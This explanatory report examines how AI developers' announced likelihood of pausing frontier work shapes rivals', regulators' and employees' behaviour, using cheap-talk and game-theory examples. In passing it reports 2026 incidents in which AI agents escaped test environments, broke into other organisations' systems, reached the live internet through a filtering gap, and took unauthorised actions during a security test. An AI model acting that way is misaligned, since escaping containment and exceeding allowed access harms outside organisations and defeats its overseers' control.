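# How a developer's announced likelihood of pausing changes rivals', regulators' and employees' behavior

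## What is an announced likelihood of pausing, and what have developers said?

An announced likelihood of pausing is an AI developer's public statement, in numbers or words, of how likely it is to halt some of its own work for safety reasons. The developers that matter most are the few companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. As early as 2023, campaigners published an open letter asking such companies to pause giant AI experiments. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from security tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and got into other organisations' systems, and both companies halted parts of their training.

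Unlike most forecasters, a developer that announces how likely it is to pause also decides the outcome. The announcement can change the developer's own reasons for pausing, because a rival may speed up on hearing that the developer expects to stop, a legislator may drop a bill, and an engineer may resign or join. How people react depends first on what they think the developer said, and the terms used for pausing are imprecise.

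### What counts as a pause

A developer pauses when, for safety reasons, it stops a stated part of its frontier AI work. Outsiders can hardly check an announced pause unless the developer states its scope, length and reason.

Most of the confusion is about which activities a pause covers. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text and other data. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and is rewarded when it succeeds at a task. They also run evaluations, use finished models inside the company (increasingly for research on the next model) and release them to customers. A company can stop any one of these activities, continue the others, and truthfully say it has paused.

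Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities advance without halting development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but that companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability get built in a given jurisdiction, which leaves room for a full stop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes pacing as a combination of collective action among the labs and government intervention, so a single company could not do it alone.

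A delayed release is narrower than a pause in training. The model already exists and its developer can keep using it internally, so only customers have to wait. A commercial delay happens for reasons unrelated to safety, such as late chips or engineers who are still busy with the previous model. Outsiders may be able to distinguish it from a pause only by the reason the company gives.

### Forecast, pledge and conditional pledge

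"We think there is a 40% chance that we will pause" is a forecast. "We will pause" is a pledge, and "we will pause if our model does X" is a conditional pledge. A developer can break a pledge but not a 40% forecast, because the forecast is consistent with both pausing and not pausing. Only a long run of such forecasts would show whether the probabilities were accurate.

Few listeners will take a developer's announced likelihood of pausing as a neutral estimate. They will hear it as partly a statement of intent, because the developer is predicting its own decision. Like someone who says there is a 40% chance they will come to a party, the developer could settle the question by deciding. A figure between 0% and 100% therefore means either that the decision depends on events or that the developer prefers to keep it open.

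A little arithmetic separates the two. Take an invented company, Developer A, which publishes a 40% chance that, within 12 months, it will halt all frontier training for at least 30 days for safety reasons. Suppose that only a serious warning sign, such as a model escaping its test environment, would make it halt. The published figure is then a product:

chance of a pause = (chance that a warning sign appears) × (chance that the company halts, given the sign)

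An announced 40% likelihood of pausing could mean a 40% chance of warning signs and a company certain to pause if they appear (0.4 × 1). It could equally mean an 80% chance of warning signs and a 50% chance that the company would pause in response (0.8 × 0.5). The 40% figure alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The first factor is a forecast about the world, and the second is the company's own willingness to pause, which its leaders could raise to 1 tomorrow by resolving to do so. A pledge to pause if warning signs appear sets the second factor at 1 but gives no estimate of the first.

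Developer A's wording is more precise than anything a real company has offered, but it still has gaps. Researchers could keep working on better algorithms during a halt to all frontier training, and could use models trained before the halt to help them. Outsiders would also have to take the company's word that it paused "for safety reasons."

### What developers have said

No leading developer appears to have published a number like Developer A's as of early December 2026. The numbers in circulation measure other things. Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15 to 25%, according to a commenter under StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, but that is a probability of disaster, and a company could hold it while thinking its own pause very likely or very unlikely. What exists is a record of verbal statements, nearly all of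 them from the second half of 2026. (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on which safeguards its models need at which levels of capability, once held a conditional pledge to pause, which the company has dropped.)

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, head of the company's research institute, made the case in a blog post, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. They argued that a slowdown without global coordination could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, which would add to the pressure on everyone else. By that reasoning, a pause by one lab would accomplish little and might do harm. They therefore wanted a way for labs to verify that their rivals had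 stopped. Anthropic committed in the post to exploring a verification system but gave no indication of what it would do without one. OpenAI, in a report published a day earlier, said that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic governments must set the rules.

By the start of September, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the signatories. On September 9, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported his view that labs may need to slow down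 as AI automates more research and monitoring becomes less reliable. This was about as close as an OpenAI executive had then come to a forecast, and it concerned labs in general.

Amodei's September essay went further on slowing development but no further on stopping it. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said how to use the time. Models were then too weak to deceive or to mount cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught little about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that current models do teach such lessons, and that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. However, Anthropic's commitment on its own was to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its work. It left limits on speed to coordination with other companies and governments.

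Later that month, during its second training pause, OpenAI did not rule out further temporary pauses as its models grew more capable, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business daily 北京商报. This is the closest statement on record to a developer's forecast of its own pausing, but it gives little information because any probability above zero is consistent with it.

The most explicit statement came on November 30, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". The stated reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Amodei added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is worded as a conditional pledge, but its trigger is a belief held by the company's leaders,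 which outsiders can't observe. Amodei doesn't specify what evidence would change their minds or how likely it is to turn up. In terms of the product above, the second factor is 1 and the first has no number, though Amodei presumably puts it low, given the view that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". In *Today's AI safety posts*, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) compared the two essays and found that Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman were more concerned with how far it gets ahead of people. In the passages that Reece and the news reports quote, neither essay gives a probability that its writers' own company will stop.

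### What developers have done

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then an unreleased model, had critical hacking abilities, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model's development (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a fuller account, with two reasons for the decision. The first was preliminary evidence that Astra might cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The pause lasted two weeks. Reports described its scope differently, and the broadest description made it sound much larger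 than it was. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote that OpenAI had paused "frontier training efforts", Nolan that it had paused some AI training, and Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), that the halt covered some reinforcement learning.

Anthropic disclosed its own training pause around the start of September. According to Nolan, it had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. 北京商报 reported a narrower pause, in which Anthropic froze the configuration of some reinforcement-learning environments and suspended non-essential training. The public learned of the pause only weeks after it began, so rivals and regulators had no advance announcement to react to.

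OpenAI's second pause had the widest scope of any. On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot, though it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" (running the models with the ability to act) for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the company's public interface for programmers kept running. The halt was the second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

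OpenAI set no date for ending this pause, but said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause ended on October 1. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the new defences, an offline training environment whose boundaries the company had set its strongest models to attack. Outsiders could thus compare what OpenAI had said it would do with what it did, but only by relying on its own report.

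No incident prompted Anthropic's three steps of November 30. The largest was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, in pre-training its next model. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay did not seem to worry investors. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though a single day's trading cannot show why.

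This delay is also the hardest to tell from a commercial one. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one generation of models and would have spent the six weeks and the computing power on later stages of training anyway, and the announcement does not rule this out.

Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, put this step in the headline, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, led with the training delay. Readers of the two stories could therefore understand differently what Anthropic had stopped. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the steps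 separately and adds that they delayed some launches.

The third step is for Anthropic to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to prevent the tightest loop of self-improvement, in which each new model immediately starts work on its successor, and to give human researchers time to study the new model. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement and presented the 14 days as an experiment that may grow longer. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, nonetheless called it a "promise", and a lame one. Anthropic could end an experiment without breaking its word, but by Häggström's description, ending the wait would break a promise.

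The stated length of a measure is a poor guide to its effect. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects of both measures using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The six-week delay in pre-training, with other research continuing, postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, postponed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The model is speculative and its estimates have wide uncertainty, but it is plausible that the wait has the larger effect, because it recurs with every new model while the six-week delay holds up only one training run.

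| Step (2026) | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | Would it meet Developer A's terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training | Two weeks | Hugging Face incident; Astra's possible hacking ability | No: too short and too narrow |
| Anthropic, disclosed around September 1 | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in July | Probably not: some training seems to have continued |
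| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent reached the live internet | No: too short |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Higher standard of security and alignment | No: too narrow |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve | Misuse | No: training continues |
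| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Preventing the tightest loop of self-improvement | No: training continues |

Two companies took six steps in about four months, and probably none of them would have counted as the halt that Developer A forecast. A developer could therefore announce a very low likelihood of such a halt and still stop parts of its work every few weeks. Someone who understood "pause" as loosely as the headlines use it would think that developer was dishonest, or at least badly calibrated.

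### Who is listening

Rivals, regulators and employees would each want to learn something different from Developer A's announced 40% likelihood of pausing. A rival wants to know how much ground it could gain, so the pause's scope and length matter more to it than the motive. A 30-day pause in training helps a rival less if Developer A's researchers spend it preparing the next run. The rival also cares about when the pause would happen, but it can learn very little about that from "within 12 months".

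A regulator has to decide whether the company can be left to restrain itself, and a 40% likelihood of pausing could support either answer. If the figure is 0.4 × 1, the company thinks a serious warning sign is 40% likely within the year and is certain it would pause in response. If it is 0.8 × 0.5, the company thinks a warning sign is 80% likely and sees an even chance that it would keep training anyway, which is an argument for a law. A regulator would want to know the two factors separately and have some way to check the second.

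Employees know more than rivals or regulators about what happens inside the company, and many have tied their careers to the belief that its leaders would stop if they had to. They will pay less attention to the 40% than to the second factor, which is whether those leaders would actually halt the run if a model did something alarming.

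## When do audiences believe the figure?

Rivals, regulators and employees know that Developer A has a stake in what they believe about it. A company that hopes to prevent a law wants to look likely to pause, and a company selling shares may want to look unlikely to pause. Developer A gives up nothing by publishing "40%", and nobody can hold it to the figure. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Listeners can still learn from them, but they learn less the more the speaker's interests differ from their own.

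### How much cheap talk can tell a listener

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model, in which a speaker knows something a listener doesn't, and the listener acts on whatever the speaker's message leads them to believe. Suppose Developer A knows its true chance of pausing, and a regulator starts out thinking every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. The regulator wants to believe the true figure, but Developer A wants the regulator to believe one 10 percentage points higher.

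If the regulator took the published figure at face value, Developer A would add 10 points to it. The regulator would foresee this and subtract 10, so Developer A would add 20, and so on, which means no exact figure would be credible. With a 10-point gap between its true chance of pausing and the one it wants the regulator to believe, Developer A can credibly say only whether that chance is below or above 30%.

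The line falls at 30% because a developer whose true chance of pausing is exactly 30% has no reason to prefer either message. It would like the regulator to believe 40%. If it says "below", the regulator guesses 15%, the middle of the lower band. If it says "above", the regulator guesses 65%, the middle of the upper band. Both guesses miss 40% by 25 points. A developer with a lower chance prefers "below" and one with a higher chance prefers "above", so both tell the truth.

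If the gap is *b* (as a fraction, so 10 points is 0.1), each band is wider than the one beneath it by 4*b*. A gap of 2 points allows up to five bands, and a gap of 5 points allows up to three: 0 to 13%, 13 to 47%, and 47 to 100%. Once the gap reaches 25 points, there is only one band, and the regulator learns nothing. These are the best cases, and the model always allows another outcome in which the regulator ignores every figure.

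With a 10-point gap, "40%" and "90%" from Developer A mean the same thing. The bands are widest at the top, which is where a developer that exaggerates upwards wants to be, so a low figure gives the regulator more information than a high one. The reverse is true for an audience that Developer A wants to reassure that training will continue.

The model is about facts that the speaker can't change, but a developer is partly describing its own intentions. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) discusses a test that suits intentions better, which a statement passes if the speaker would want listeners to believe it only when it is true. "We will probably pause" fails this test when the listener is a regulator, because a developer that doesn't intend to pause would want to be believed just as much.

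Critics of the real developers think the gap between the developers' interests and their audiences' is large. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a potential pause in AI development. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. It also reports that the investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, but added that the rules he proposed "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker's remark is close to Crawford and Sobel's point that a listener can discount a statement because of the speaker's interests without thinking the speaker is lying.

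Developers also face the charge of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping products as so good that they're bad. Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown in June, only days after it filed confidentially to go public. If talk of danger helps sell shares, even a company that would never pause has a reason to talk about pausing.

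### One statement, several audiences

A published figure reaches every audience at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make a statement either more or less credible than it would be in private. The invented payoffs below show how. "Willing" means that Developer A really would halt training if a serious warning sign appeared.

| Developer A's gain if listeners believe it is willing | From the regulator | From investors | Total |
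|---|---|---|---|
| It is willing | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| It is unwilling | +3 | −5 | −2 |

In a private meeting with the regulator, both kinds of developer would claim to be willing to pause, because the claim is worth 3 to either. The regulator would therefore learn nothing. In a private meeting with investors, both would say they were unwilling. In public, a willing developer gains 1 by claiming to be willing and an unwilling one loses 2, so only the willing developer makes the claim and both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

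This result depends on the assumption that the public claim costs an unwilling developer 5 and a willing one only 2. An unwilling developer might lose more because its business depends on training without a break and it needs more of the investors' money. If it also lost only 2, it too would gain from the claim, and the public statement would be as uninformative as the private ones.

The opposite case, called subversion, may explain some of the silence about pausing. A developer might trust a regulator enough to tell it in confidence how likely it is to pause. But if investors would punish the same admission in public, the developer will publish a low figure or none at all. The lack of published probabilities is therefore weak evidence that companies haven't estimated them.

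### How far a high figure should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that Developer A is willing to pause. A willing developer has a 50% chance of pausing over the coming year, since a warning sign may not appear, and an unwilling one has a 5% chance. Before any announcement, the listener puts the chance of a pause at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 18.5%.

Developer A now publishes a high figure. Willing developers do this 80% of the time. If talk is cheap, unwilling ones do it nearly as often, say 60% of the time:

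belief in willingness = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 36%

The announcement raises the expected chance of a pause to only about 21%. If publishing a high figure has enough drawbacks for developers unwilling to pause that only 10% of them do it, the same announcement raises the expected chance much more.

| Unwilling developers that publish a high figure | Belief in willingness after a high figure | Chance of a pause after a high figure | Chance of a pause after a low figure |
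|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| 10% | 77% | 40% | 9% |

Willing developers behave the same way in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from what unwilling developers do. A developer therefore can't make itself more credible just by being honest. With these numbers, a listener will think Developer A is more likely than not to be willing only if the cost deters about two-thirds of unwilling developers from publishing a high figure. People will also treat a willing developer that truthfully publishes 50% as if it had said 40%, or 21%.

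### What real statements have cost

The burden of making a statement helps audiences judge it only if it falls more heavily on developers that don't mean what they say. Spence (1973) made this argument about education in *Job Market Signaling*, where a degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, as long as less able workers find it harder to get. The developers' statements of autumn 2026 vary a good deal in how well they meet this standard.

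In a September 11 interview, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), Altman said he would have no problem standing up to OpenAI's investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. He could say this whether or not he meant it. He also called the company's initial public offering (IPO, its first sale of shares to the public) "ill-timed" given the safety concerns, and said it would not happen until 2027. The delay is stronger evidence because OpenAI has to wait for the money, which a company planning to train at full speed would need most. But OpenAI can sell the shares later, and a company that wasn't ready to list for ordinary reasons could cite safety too, so the delay is only modest evidence of willingness to pause. It may matter more because it keeps public shareholders, who might object to a pause, out of the company for longer.

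The market's response to the four labs' endorsement is weaker evidence about the labs themselves. Global markets dipped on Monday, September 14, which Olson attributed to investors considering what a slowdown would do to economies. Shareholders in general bore that loss, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time. The dip would have been the same whether or not the labs meant what they endorsed. The dip does suggest that investors gave a slowdown some probability, because a statement that everyone thought empty shouldn't move prices.

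Lost customers would be a more direct cost. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' talk of slowing had unsettled some of the startups that buy from them. A startup that builds its product on next year's model has good reason to care whether it arrives. If such customers left, a developer that hadn't meant what it said would have lost them for nothing.

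Moving staff from model development to safety work directly slows a developer's progress. In recent months Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A company that secretly planned to race would lose more from these moves than one that planned to slow down. They are less convincing as a signal because Anthropic could reverse them, and outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for where its staff work.

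A developer's actions can also make its statements less believable. A week after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to three sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). This didn't contradict the essay, which asked for slower progress, not a halt to releases. But a developer unwilling to pause would have done the same, so anyone who had raised their estimate of Anthropic's likelihood of pausing after the essay had some reason to lower it.

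Actually pausing requires a larger sacrifice from a developer than any other signal it could send. Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China before trying to negotiate an international slowdown. On that view, Chinese leaders would learn more from a pause than from any announced likelihood of one.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators comes closest to what the Bayesian example requires. In September, Amodei said their job is to check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He called this the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

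Any developer that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and staff time, but a dishonest one also risks exposure, so committing to let them in should deter it more. Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with evaluators by the end of November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, calls for similar steps across the industry. If every lab lets evaluators in, doing so will no longer distinguish willing labs from unwilling ones, but the evaluators will still be able to check what each lab does.

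The main doubt is whether the evaluator is independent. Anthropic has pointed to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. Sceptics told Olson that METR has many financial and personal ties to Anthropic, which they thought would make it unacceptable to competitors. Many safety research organisations employ former lab staff and accept free use of the labs' models. An evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill may hesitate to report a broken promise, and a lab that expects this hesitation risks less by inviting the evaluator in. The strength of the signal therefore depends on terms such as who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish without permission.

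Fully independent evaluators could confirm that a training run had stopped, or that a model had escaped its test environment. But even they would have to rely on plans, budgets and past conduct to judge whether a company's leaders would stop the next run after such an escape.

### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, six weeks after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic addressed investors by publishing its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its first public sale of shares. US law penalises false statements in such a filing, so exaggerating there is riskier than in a blog post. Both documents are public, so it would be easy to notice if a developer told investors something different from what it told the public.

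The essay and the prospectus differ most in their verbs. In the essay, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve, and that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". In the prospectus, the company warned that safety measures *may* slow its gains in capability compared with competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also said it decides case by case whether to develop and release models (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*), and that its risk assessments might lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model. Lawyers write "may" in nearly every risk factor, so the word is poor evidence of a change of heart. Still, these passages warn investors that Anthropic could slow down without committing it to do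 so.

From a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not pace the frontier by itself, since everything else had to happen across the industry. The September essay took the same position, so the company told both audiences the same thing on that point. But the filing also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. Radar Digital put the delay in its headline that day (*Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training*, 2026). The company was thus already accepting some delay alone, though it presented this as a security measure. Five weeks later it announced its further steps.

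The documents differ more on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. According to the essay, companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes passages from the filing in which Anthropic also warns investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could carry over into the training of future models. A reader who takes all of this seriously will conclude that Anthropic fears both self-improvement and falling behind in it, and should therefore think a long pause by Anthropic alone is less likely.

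Mowshowitz also thought that the company was playing down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing deals with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but this doesn't refute him, because those pages include the ordinary risks of any growing business. The filing does explicitly warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which very few companies selling shares would volunteer.

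Whether audiences believe the figure depends on money and control as much as on wording. Anthropic's amended filing shows $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, against third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, though revenue is growing fast. A pause in training would not waste all of the spending, because the computers could still serve customers. But a long pause would be expensive, which makes it less likely and more convincing if it happens.

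Anthropic's leaders could probably ignore shareholders who objected to a pause. According to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. These arrangements make it more believable that the leaders could pause, but leave outsiders with little power to make them do so. Sharma points out that outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust's terms must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year.

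The jump in Anthropic's shares on November 30 doesn't show that investors like pauses. Nolan reported that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed and some experts dismiss. The six-week delay may also have been the one in the prospectus, which the market already knew about. If investors did reward the announcement, they aren't the disciplining audience in Farrell and Gibbons' model. A developer unwilling to pause would then gain from both investors and the regulator by announcing a high figure, so the figure would be cheap talk again.

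### Whether AI companies keep their promises

Listeners have seen AI companies make voluntary promises before, and the 30% in the Bayesian example stands for the starting belief they formed from that experience.

The most systematic check covers the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Scores were lowest for securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

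These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero, even though there are respectable reasons to keep security measures private. The 53% therefore means that for about half of the companies' promises, outsiders had no public evidence that they were kept, not that companies broke about half of them. For a listener deciding whether to believe the next promise, this lack of evidence is nearly as bad as a broken promise.

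Some promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. How much the pledge required therefore depended on those thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 policies that companies had published after the summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The policies scored between 8% and 35%. Among other gaps, almost none specified the level of capability at which the company would pause development. The study graded only what companies wrote, so it can't show whether they would have stopped.

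A pledge that includes a number can still be too vague for outsiders to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with the team, it never came close to getting that share, and the company repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*). OpenAI had disbanded the team by the time this was reported. The pledge gave a percentage and a period but no schedule, and OpenAI didn't publish who used its computing power, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked to a reporter.

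### What makes a figure checkable

Developer A's announcement already has two of the features that the 20% pledge lacked: a fairly tight definition of the event and a deadline. On the last day, outsiders can tell whether the event happened, which they could not do with Amodei's promise to stop "if we ever came to believe differently".

One year's outcome is still weak evidence about a probability. After a costly high figure, the listener described earlier thought Developer A 77% likely to be willing to pause. That belief rises to about 97% if Developer A pauses within the year, but falls only to about 64% if it doesn't, because willing developers also go a year without pausing half the time. A developer that never meant to pause could therefore keep much of its credibility for several years.

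Scheduled updates let outsiders check the figure sooner. Suppose a warning sign is equally likely to appear in any month. An honest developer that announces 40% for the year should then lower the figure to about 23% after six quiet months and about 4% when one month remains. A developer that still announces 40% in the eleventh month has either learned something alarming, which it should be able to describe, or isn't forecasting. Fixing the dates in advance also matters, because a developer that updates whenever it likes can raise the figure before a vote on a bill and lower it before a sale of shares.

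Outside verification helps most when the developer publishes the chance of a warning sign separately from the chance that it would halt training in response. The developer would also have to define the sign, for instance as a model reaching the internet from a closed test. An outside evaluator working inside the company can then report that the sign has appeared, whatever the developer does next. If training continues, everyone learns that the promised response was less reliable than it seemed, without waiting for the year to end.

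Sharma's advice to company boards would give the evaluator more to inspect before any sign appears. Sharma says a board should specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it, and should record the reasons for any override before a release. The board should also ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue and how the delay would affect cash and staff pay. If a developer announces a 40% chance of a 30-day halt but has never worked out how it would pay for one, its listeners have good reason to assume a lower chance.

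## Do rivals slow down or speed up?

A rival that expects Developer A to pause might slow down, because it no longer has to hurry, or speed up, because it sees a chance to take the lead. Its choice depends on how it values the possible outcomes, so the same announced likelihood could make one rival slow down and another speed up.

### Three kinds of rival

Suppose Developer A has one rival, Developer B. Each must either slow down (which here includes pausing) or race, without seeing the other's choice. Let *p* be the probability B assigns to A slowing down. The invented payoffs below show what each outcome is worth to B in three standard games.

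| Game | Both slow | B slows alone | B races alone | Both race | When B slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | If *p* is above 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Never |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | If *p* is below 1/2 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, so each joins only if they trust the other to join. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants to keep going only if the other will swerve.

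The thresholds come from comparing B's average payoff from slowing with its average payoff from racing. In the stag hunt, slowing is worth 4 if A slows and nothing if A races, which averages 4*p*. Racing is worth 3 if A slows and 2 if A races, which averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is therefore better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Slowing is still worth 4*p*, which would be more only if *p* were above 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so B always races, whatever A publishes.

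In chicken, B's expected payoff is 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, if it slows and 4*p* if it races. B therefore slows only if *p* is below 1/2. If A raised its published figure from 40% to 80% and B believed it, B would switch from slowing to racing. In the stag hunt, the same change would make B switch from racing to slowing.

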